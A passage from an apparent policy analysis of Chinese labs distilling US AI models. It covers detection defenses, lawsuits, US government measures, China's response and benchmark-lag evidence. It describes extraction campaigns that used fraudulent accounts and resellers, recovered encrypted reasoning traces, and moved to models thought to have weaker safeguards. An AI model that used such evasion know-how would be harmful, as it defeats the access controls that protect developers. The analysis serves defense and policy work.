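If the developer banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would ban about 22 honest customers for each distiller. Checking for links between accounts makes the result far more reliable, but the calculation assumes that honest customers rarely have such links, and a reseller's customers often do. If 20,000 of the 99,950 wrongly flagged accounts serve a reseller's ordinary customers, and 80 percent of those also have suspicious links, distillers' share of the accounts that fail both checks falls from 88 to 18 percent. Anthropic would ban the reseller's accounts anyway for breaking its rules on resale.

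The damage from a false alarm also depends on what the developer does next. A customer who loses an account knows it and can complain. Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer giving suspects altered answers to banning them, because a ban alerts distillers, who can then open new accounts, while altered answers waste their money. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get answers with digressions and false starts and not find out why.

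Javaheri and colleagues think judging related requests together is more promising than trying to protect each answer. It could also catch companies that use a model to grade answers, a practice that hiding or altering the model's reasoning does little to prevent. Based on public reports, they think such monitoring mostly detects campaigns after the fact. Anthropic blocks some requests as they arrive, but that did not prevent DeepSeek's heavy use of Claude in July.

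Blocking has had its clearest success in cybersecurity, where Anthropic restricts what Fable will do for any user. When Zhipu tried to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills, these restrictions disrupted enough of the attempt that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then continued the campaign with Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

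The other defenses can probably achieve about the same against a well-funded company. They force it to send more requests, clean up more data and replace more accounts, and they sometimes help identify the company. Even a few months' delay helps a developer that releases a better model in the meantime.

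## Terms of service, the courts and government measures

Distillation itself is not illegal. The American companies complain that Chinese laboratories broke their terms of service, often by using false accounts. They could sue, but the accused companies are in China and often reach the models through resellers. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken their accusations to Congress, and the American government has responded with warnings, advice and proposals for sanctions.

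### What the terms forbid

OpenAI restricts using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. OpenAI's business terms have allowed customers to train classifiers and similar tools for their own use, and to fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service. Google's terms for developers who use Gemini have contained a similar ban on building competing models.

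Under rules like OpenAI's, an insurer could use GPT's answers to train a small program that sorts claims letters, provided it kept the program to itself. It would break the terms if it used them to train a general chatbot and sold it. Many cases fall in between. For example, it isn't obvious whether a model that only drafts contracts competes with ChatGPT, which drafts contracts among many other things.

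Some developers permit distillation. OpenRouter has a setting that sends a customer's requests only to those developers' models, but CNAS points out that the customer has to turn it on.

A Chinese laboratory that uses Claude also breaks Anthropic's rules on location and ownership, whatever it does with the answers. This breach is easier to prove than distillation because Anthropic has the account records but not the laboratory's training data.

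### Four ways to sue

The most obvious claim is breach of contract. The model's owner would have to prove that the defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai buys 100,000 saved Claude conversations from a reseller. The reseller accepted Anthropic's terms when opening its accounts, but the laboratory never did. Anthropic could sue the reseller, who may be one anonymous person with little money. To win a claim against the laboratory, Anthropic would have to prove something else, such as that the laboratory knew about the contract and induced the reseller to break it.

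Anthropic's loss is also hard to prove. If the reseller paid for its tokens, Anthropic lost only the business that later went to a better competitor, and nobody outside the laboratory that trained on the conversations knows how much they improved its model.

Copyright is the weakest basis for a claim. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture. If anyone contributed enough creative work to a model's answer to count as its author, it would be the customer who wrote the prompt. In 2023 a Beijing court granted copyright in an AI-generated picture to the man who had prompted it. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers any rights the companies have in the outputs. Finally, copyright protects wording but not methods of solving problems, which are often the most valuable thing a student model learns.

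A company's contract claim can also be weaker if it does not hold copyright in the copied material. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, which collects data from websites, partly because X was using its terms to control copying of posts it did not own. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers, though a court might treat a paid service differently from public posts.

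Trade secret law protects valuable information from being obtained by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's ordinary answers are hard to protect this way because the company sells them to millions of customers. But in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that using a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. A model's owner could argue that millions of answers together reveal something that no single answer does.

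The trade secret claim is stronger for the reasoning traces that Anthropic encrypts, which several Chinese companies sometimes recovered. The distiller would reply that American law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product operates by studying it. Anthropic could answer that using false accounts and tricks to get past its protections goes well beyond reverse engineering. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets at all.

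The remaining possibility is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has. According to Just Security, it may fit better than trade secret law because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. But the Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, when it ruled that a police officer who took money to look up a license plate hadn't violated it, because he was entitled to use the database he misused. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers probably breaches the contract but doesn't violate the act. Someone who logs in with stolen credentials is at much greater risk of liability under it. A laboratory that buys conversations from a reseller may never access the model owner's computers.

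CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that payments connected with it could count as money laundering. Prosecutors could use these laws against resellers, but indicting people in China would rarely lead to a trial. An American company that won a civil case would also struggle to collect damages, except perhaps from a company like Alibaba that does business in the United States.

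OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have sued anyone over distillation. The nearest precedent is a civil case that Microsoft brought in December 2024 against the operators of a proxy service who had resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers used the service to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The case shows that an American company can sue resellers abroad, but it was much easier to prove than a typical distillation case, because the credentials were stolen and Microsoft did not have to show that anyone had trained a model on the outputs.

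### The charge of inconsistency

The companies that object to distillation trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking permission. After Anthropic's February accusations, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organizations over their training data, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

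Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, and that authors can sue an American company. It also argues that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities from the Chinese military, however the American companies behaved.

The point about courts is sound. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But that case also weakens the contrast in methods, since downloading pirated books is hardly more respectable than opening an account under a false name. The national security argument does not depend on the contrast. It justifies government action against distillation without establishing that the companies have been wronged.

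In court, American AI companies defend their training on books and articles as fair use, a legal exception that permits some unlicensed copying. If they argued that training on Claude's or ChatGPT's text infringes copyright, they would undermine that defense.

### The White House memorandum

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). He accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), the administration promised to share information about the campaigns, help companies coordinate their defenses, help develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account.

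The memorandum doesn't require companies to do anything and imposes no penalties. Uren compared its promises with the ineffective steps the United States took during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. Kratsios was more hopeful. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he wrote that as the defenses improved, companies that relied on distillation should have little confidence in their models.

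Coordination among the companies also needs legal changes that the memorandum did not make. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, so antitrust law limits what they may agree on or tell each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that courts would probably allow them to share narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, but that cautious company lawyers will hold it back until the government says that sharing it is allowed. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave that assurance for cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress put it into law the next year.

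CNAS also raises a problem with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. The act lets a provider disclose some information to protect its own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this exception covers regular sharing across the industry.

The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal protest to Beijing. In June President Trump signed another memorandum, mostly about military use of AI. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, it also calls for protecting American models from Chinese distillation.

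### H.R. 8283

The main bill in the House of Representatives is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. A week later, the Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43–0. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Just Security expected that lawmakers might add it to the annual defense bill. If the distillation measure does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

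As introduced, the bill would give most of its duties to the government:

| Deadline after the bill becomes law | Duty |
|---|---|
| 180 days | The State Department identifies foreign organizations that have carried out "model extraction attacks", and the resellers that help them |
| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress, then updates the report every year for three years |
| 210 days | The Commerce Department publishes advice on detecting and preventing attacks |
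| 210 days | A committee of agencies votes on adding attackers and resellers to the Entity List |
| No deadline | The State Department publishes a list of attackers |

Companies could voluntarily share information with the government in confidence. The president would be allowed, but not required, to freeze the attackers' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them. Just Security sees the president's discretion as a strength, because the president could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped distilling.

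Oddly, the required Entity List vote would cover only attacks that take place after the State Department finishes its first assessment. If the bill became law on January 1 and the department took the full 180 days, it would finish on June 30. The committee would then have to vote by July 30, on attacks from the previous 30 days. The campaigns that prompted the bill would not require a vote, although the president could still impose sanctions for them. These provisions are from the bill as introduced, which may not be the final text because a congressional committee amended it.

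Much of the criticism concerns the definition of an attack. The bill as introduced defines it as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to train or improve another model, by getting around access controls, using false or unauthorized credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. The government could infer that purpose from circumstances such as the number of requests, coordination among accounts and the timing of another model's development.

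The third way needs no deception. Suppose a university group in Toronto opens an account in its own name, collects 20,000 answers from ChatGPT and trains an openly available chatbot on them, much as the makers of Alpaca did in 2023 with another OpenAI model. If OpenAI's terms forbid this, the group has carried out a "model extraction attack". The bill counts any foreign person who does so as an "entity of concern", not just those in China or Russia, so the State Department could put the group on its public list. The government would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but a university's lawyers might still advise researchers against it.

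Nathan Lambert has objected that loose definitions would harm ordinary research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan on the criticism, explains that terms of service vary by company and can change often, so a company could in effect change what counts as an attack by editing its own terms. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. That would exclude the Toronto group and still cover most of the campaigns Anthropic has described. It could miss a company that buys saved conversations, unless the law also covered buyers who knew how the seller had obtained them.

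何 also reports concern about the evidence behind the public list. The State Department could not publish an American company's confidential information without that company's permission, so an accused company might never see the evidence against it. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for every name listed. Just Security is more optimistic about the assessments. It says they would give the debate a more reliable basis than disclosures by the companies distillers targeted, and might establish how much particular laboratories depend on distillation.

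Other proposals are milder. In October, members of both parties introduced a bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In a joint report on Chinese models published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended imposing costs on what it called illicit extraction.

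### What the Entity List would and would not stop

Sellers need a license to export American technology to organizations on the Entity List. The government can add an organization if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. That is far easier than proving a trade secret case, and according to Just Security, the published evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax is already enough to list them.

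But listing a company might not stop it from using Claude. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not treat access to a model through an API as an export of a controlled item. American companies would have to screen their customers more carefully, but they might still be allowed to answer a listed company's requests. CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency over distillation and forbid Americans to provide AI services to named companies. That ban would cover direct customers, but a company that already conceals its identity by buying through resellers would evade it the same way.

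The case of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, supports these doubts. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. Anthropic nevertheless attributes 3.4 million exchanges to it over 17 days in June and July 2026. This is only a rough test, because Zhipu was already on the list and could not get off it just by giving up distillation.

### Chengdu and the September advisory

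American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that American officials warned that some of the collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Even a sincere offer would have been hard to apply, since no American court seems to have decided when distillation counts as theft.

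On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued advisory AA26-251A. They accused six Chinese companies of distillation that formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the main allegations:

| Company | Period | Alleged target |
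|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Claude and GPT |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Not given | Reasoning traces and reinforcement learning data, with attempts on Claude Code |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Reasoning and programming skills |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

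The agencies' claims are more credible because they can draw on intelligence that the companies lack, but the advisory is still an accusation that outsiders cannot check. Two of its details also seem hard to reconcile with other public information. According to CyberScoop, the agencies allege that DeepSeek trained R1 on data from models that included Grok 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used its data only for later versions of R1 or for other models. The agencies also list Fable 5 among 18 American models that they say Moonshot distilled, but the only attempt to distill Fable described in a report Anthropic published two days later was Zhipu's.

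The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. That may be true, but the data could have been cheap to buy. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so even 10 billion tokens would have cost $100,000, less than 2 percent of DeepSeek's figure.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

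The advisory is not binding. It recommends that American companies improve their detection, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that altered answers would also harm honest customers flagged by mistake. The agencies suggest informing legitimate researchers, but a company that could reliably identify them would have much less need for the advice.

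### China's answer

Chinese officials have rejected each accusation. In April the embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", and in September an embassy spokesman described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The Ministry of Commerce gave a longer reply on September 9. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies have also distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. Just Security thinks restricting exports of critical minerals would be the most damaging countermeasure.

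American developers do train on Chinese models' outputs, as the OpenThoughts group did with R1 and QwQ-32B. But DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly allows distillation, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it. The ministry's comparison therefore shows that Chinese laboratories are more generous with their models, but it doesn't show that Americans took anything without permission.

In the ministry's fuller statement, reported in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the spokesperson also accuses some American companies of abusing their competitive advantage by writing broad regional restrictions into user agreements, and suggests that Washington is endorsing those terms. This directly challenges the idea that breaking an American company's terms is wrong. It also suggests that an American company would have little hope of enforcing them in a Chinese court.

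Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. There is no sign that the two leaders reached an agreement on distillation.

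### Has any of this deterred distillation?

The reported dates suggest that the measures of early 2026 deterred very little. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, and the State Department named the same three in April. Anthropic later attributed 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Alibaba's campaign began by April 22, the day before the White House memorandum, then grew over the following weeks and continued through July.

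These figures can't show what the companies would have done without the warnings, and better detection may account for some of the apparent growth. But companies seriously worried about the consequences would be unlikely to send millions of requests within weeks of a formal American protest.

It is too early to judge the September advisory in the same way. Anthropic's latest report, published in September, covers campaigns that had ended by July, so a lack of new public reports this autumn would be weak evidence that the advisory had worked. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, but the accusation may concern conduct from before the advisory.

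These events also do not show that penalties would fail, because the accused companies have so far faced mostly warnings. In WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that one reason for the restraint was that Trump might not want to upset relations with Xi before their meeting in May. The two have since met again, and the same concern will apply to any future meeting.

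The Chinese companies may have more to fear from their own government. The internet regulator's investigation gives DeepSeek and Moonshot a strong reason to stop forwarding Chinese customers' requests to Claude, but not to stop distilling Claude with prompts they write themselves.

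## How much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains

If American companies stopped unauthorized distillation, Chinese developers would probably fall further behind, but it is hard to tell how far. American officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese models have come close to American ones. Several people who train models or study Chinese laboratories think it is one useful method among many. Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation adds to a leading Chinese model, so both sides rely on indirect evidence.

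### The case that distillation is the main cause

The NSA, CISA and FBI, which called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, write in their joint advisory of September 2026 that it lets the companies develop models in much less time and for less money. The executive summary gives no figure for either saving. In the Reuters report that AsiaOne published in November, an American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Intelligence could well reveal that a company's managers plan their work around distillation, but not how good their models would be without it.

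CNAS infers that distillation helps Chinese companies from the amount of effort they have put into it. These companies are technically skilled and compete fiercely with one another, so CNAS writes that their effort would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not helping them.

This is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but weak evidence of how much, because distillation is so cheap. If each of the 3,500 accounts Alibaba used at its peak was a $200 monthly subscription, together they would cost $700,000 a month. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Chan (2026) puts Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years, or about $1.5 billion a month. Even if Alibaba had to replace every account ten times a month, the accounts would cost only about half of 1 percent of that, so a small improvement would justify the expense.

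CNAS also cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. It also cites Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, who seemed to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. Their remarks are evidence that many companies distill, and perhaps that some insiders worry about it, but neither estimated how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' progress.

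CNAS's last argument is about data. American developers buy expert-written examples and reinforcement learning tasks from specialized firms such as Scale AI and Mechanize. China has no comparable industry, so CNAS suspects that Chinese developers depend on American models for this material.

### The case that it is secondary

Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, agrees about the shortage of data but draws the opposite conclusion. When Xu visited leading Chinese laboratories, one team said it had tried local data vendors and found their work too poor to use. Xu sees distillation as a shortcut around this problem, but thinks China could build a data industry much more easily than the most advanced chipmaking machines, so losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. Beren Millidge made a similar point in June, adding that Chinese developers could hire experts to write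 solutions, as American developers do, but that a model's answers are far cheaper.

Xu expected the loss to hurt independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot most, because Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic's September figures fit this poorly, since Alibaba made about four fifths of the exchanges. Alibaba may have had more money to spend on them, but it evidently still wanted Claude's data despite having its own.

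Nathan Lambert mainly argues that the best models now get most of their later improvement from reinforcement learning. In July, in the podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand responded to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson had argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a strong American model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert objected that using a model like Fable to grade the tens of millions of attempts in a large run would be "insanely expensive" and slow.

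The expense may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. Suppose a training run has 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, and Claude Opus 5.5 reads each attempt once to grade it. At the October price of $4 per million input tokens reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), this would cost $6 million, and resellers charge far less. Long programming tasks could cost ten times as much. Speed is the stronger objection, because the training has to wait for the grades. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, notes that developers want a fast grader running on or near their own processors. Anthropic did find companies using Claude as a grader, but has not said how much of any training run depended on it.

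Lambert thinks distillation can gain a developer "a few months" in a particular area, and he and Brand see other causes of Chinese progress. Lambert thinks Chinese companies now have much more compute than they did for their previous models, partly from smuggled chips and partly from chips they use in other countries. They also serve fewer users than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves a larger share of their chips for training. Brand was struck by how single-mindedly the Chinese companies' young teams of two or three hundred people work on one model. Lambert had expected Chinese companies to fall further behind as training became more expensive, and admits that he can't fully explain why they haven't.

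They also point out that anyone can collect answers from Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi models. If distillation were enough, other developers could easily catch up with those models, and they haven't. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind the leaders than Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that a developer needs much more than a teacher's answers, but those answers could still make a large difference to a company that has everything else.

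Chan told the committee that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, and gave examples of original engineering. In a standard model, a step called attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. DeepSeek's sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and Zhipu has adopted it. Moonshot developed another design that can handle up to a million tokens with much less compute and memory. The companies cannot have copied these designs from Claude's answers, which reveal nothing about how Anthropic built the model. But the designs mainly save compute, and a company that uses them can also distill.

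### What 300 Chinese documents reveal

For the November report in AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it as often as it likes.

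In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. A Chinese group was therefore training a model on o1's answers two months after OpenAI released the o1 preview, and before DeepSeek released R1. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

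Alibaba researchers published a more systematic method in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Their own account of the work is firmer evidence than an accusation, but it concerns small models and one kind of skill, and GPT-4 was two years old by then.

Such documents show that distillation from American models is common in China and that researchers don't always hide it. They provide much less evidence about how the leading models were trained. The Shanghai group started from a finished Alibaba model, so its experiment can't show how Alibaba trained that model. Companies that break another company's terms also have good reason not to publish the details, so a lack of papers about distillation in a flagship model wouldn't show that its developer had avoided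 it.

A search for papers about distillation also doesn't show how much other work the same laboratories do. Neither does Reuters' earlier review of more than 80 military papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to distill American models.

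### How far behind Chinese models are

The claim that distillation narrowed the gap assumes that the gap has narrowed. The usual measure is the capability lag, the number of months since the leading models were as good as the follower's best model is now. Estimates range from about three to ten months.

Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long ago the best American model had last scored no higher, treating differences of up to 1 point as ties. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4.

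For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found an average lag of only three months up to October 2025. The difference is partly because these models include Meta's, which were ahead of the Chinese ones in the early years. Epoch AI later estimated a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

That estimate depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated the index from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on a strict comparison Kimi was five months behind. But if differences of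 up to 3 points count as ties, the first clearly better models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two and a half months before Kimi K2.6.

Raschka used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and measured from the day a developer released a model's parameters. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro came 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model whose score it matched. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its API since October 23, only 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1's release. Epoch AI's averages include the long waits between releases, so they are longer than a lag measured on the day a strong model comes out.

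The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks. It counts the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open model to reach it, usually for scores 5 percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't download. The results since mid-2024 were nearly the same for Chinese models alone.

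Open developers may have trained on public test questions or tuned their models to do well on them. Lambert also wrote in Interconnects that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer than they are. But the private results could exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

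*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier on the institute's own cybersecurity tests.

| Measurement | Models and tests | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese, many benchmarks | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, many benchmarks | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
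| Epoch AI | Open-weight, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, many benchmarks | December 2026 | 3 months |

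The trend is also uncertain. AISI measured a cybersecurity gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so that gap has since narrowed. Raschka's figures for the gap at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But the LessWrong analysis, which predates both Kimi models, found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew. If so, the gap widened while Anthropic was detecting large distillation campaigns. Distillation may still have helped, since the gap might have widened more without it, but the widening weakens the case for treating a narrowing gap as proof that distillation worked.

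### Why the lag does not reveal the cause

Two companies can end up equally far behind the leader in very different ways. Suppose each has a tenth of the leader's compute. Distillation makes Company A's compute four times as effective, and its own methods add a little. Company B has excellent methods and gains little from distillation.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, as a share of the leader's | 10% | 10% |
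| Multiplied by distillation | 4 | 1.25 |
| Multiplied by its own methods | 1.25 | 4 |
| Effective compute | 50% | 50% |
| Effective compute without distillation | 12.5% | 40% |

The two companies' models would be equally good and equally far behind the leader's. The companies differ only in the last row, which no benchmark can measure while both are distilling. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold, which would put a real company closer to A, but this guess is based mostly on small models.

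CNAS describes an experiment that would settle how much distillation contributes, in which a researcher trains a Chinese company's model twice under identical conditions, once with the data from American models and once without. But outsiders have neither the company's starting model nor its training data, and the borrowed data are scattered across several American companies' records. Two full training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might soon be out of date, because a teacher model that grades 10,000-token tasks well may be much less useful for tasks that take 10 million tokens.

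A company could run a cheaper version of the experiment by keeping one pre-trained base and repeating only the later training, once with Claude's answers and once with answers from the next best source. This is the useful comparison because a company that lost access to Claude would use answers from an open model or its own earlier models, or pay people to write some. Brand raises this question too, and doubts that anyone will publish the result, since the company would have to reveal how it extracted the data.

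Chinese models' strengths and weaknesses also don't show how much of their progress came from distillation. According to CNAS, these models come closer to American ones on programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Programming may be easier to distill, but it is also the skill that customers pay for, so a company with little compute would concentrate on it anyway. CNAS concedes that the evidence fits both explanations. The difference could also arise because SWE-bench's problems are public and many of ARC-AGI's are not.

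### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Chinese models have kept improving since Anthropic tightened its rules, but this would be good evidence that their developers don't need American models only if they had lost access to them. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its main index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. By Anthropic's account, however, Moonshot was still using Claude in July, and it can train on the saved responses for as long as they are useful. Testing whether a company can progress without American models would require one that is known to have lost access for longer than it takes to develop a new model.

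The timing of K3.1 Pro is more informative. It reached customers 52 days after Fable 5.1, which left very little time to collect the new model's answers, train on them, run reinforcement learning and test the result. If Moonshot distilled Claude for K3.1 Pro, the model probably learned mostly from older Claude versions and then surpassed them. The White House's claim that Moonshot used Fable to create Kimi K3 has a similar timing problem, because by Raschka's dates the first Fable model came out only 37 days before K3.

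Models that American companies don't sell widely, such as Anthropic's Mythos, offer another test. If a Chinese developer that had never been able to query Mythos matched its abilities after the usual lag of a few months, the developer must have made the final gains on its own, even if it had distilled weaker American models earlier.

Private and newly written tests can show whether a model's ability is real, which is a separate question from where that ability came from. Everyday use is a rough test of this kind. Brand, who tried Kimi K3 for programming, put it at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, models about three to four months older. He found its code simple and readable, but said it missed unusual cases that OpenAI's models caught. A model tuned for benchmarks but with little real ability would have done much worse.

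A close match with a suspected teacher doesn't by itself prove distillation. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2 equaled Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distill cybersecurity skills from that same Claude model. But the campaign took place in June and July, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, so most of the exchanges came too late to explain the match. Zhipu could have used Claude earlier without Anthropic noticing, but the scores alone can't establish that.

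Abilities that appeared first in Chinese models would be harder to attribute to American teachers. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so Chinese models had no general lead in that period. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a few benchmarks. Such small leads are weak evidence against distillation, because students sometimes overtake their teachers. Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A student with several teachers can also combine their strengths.

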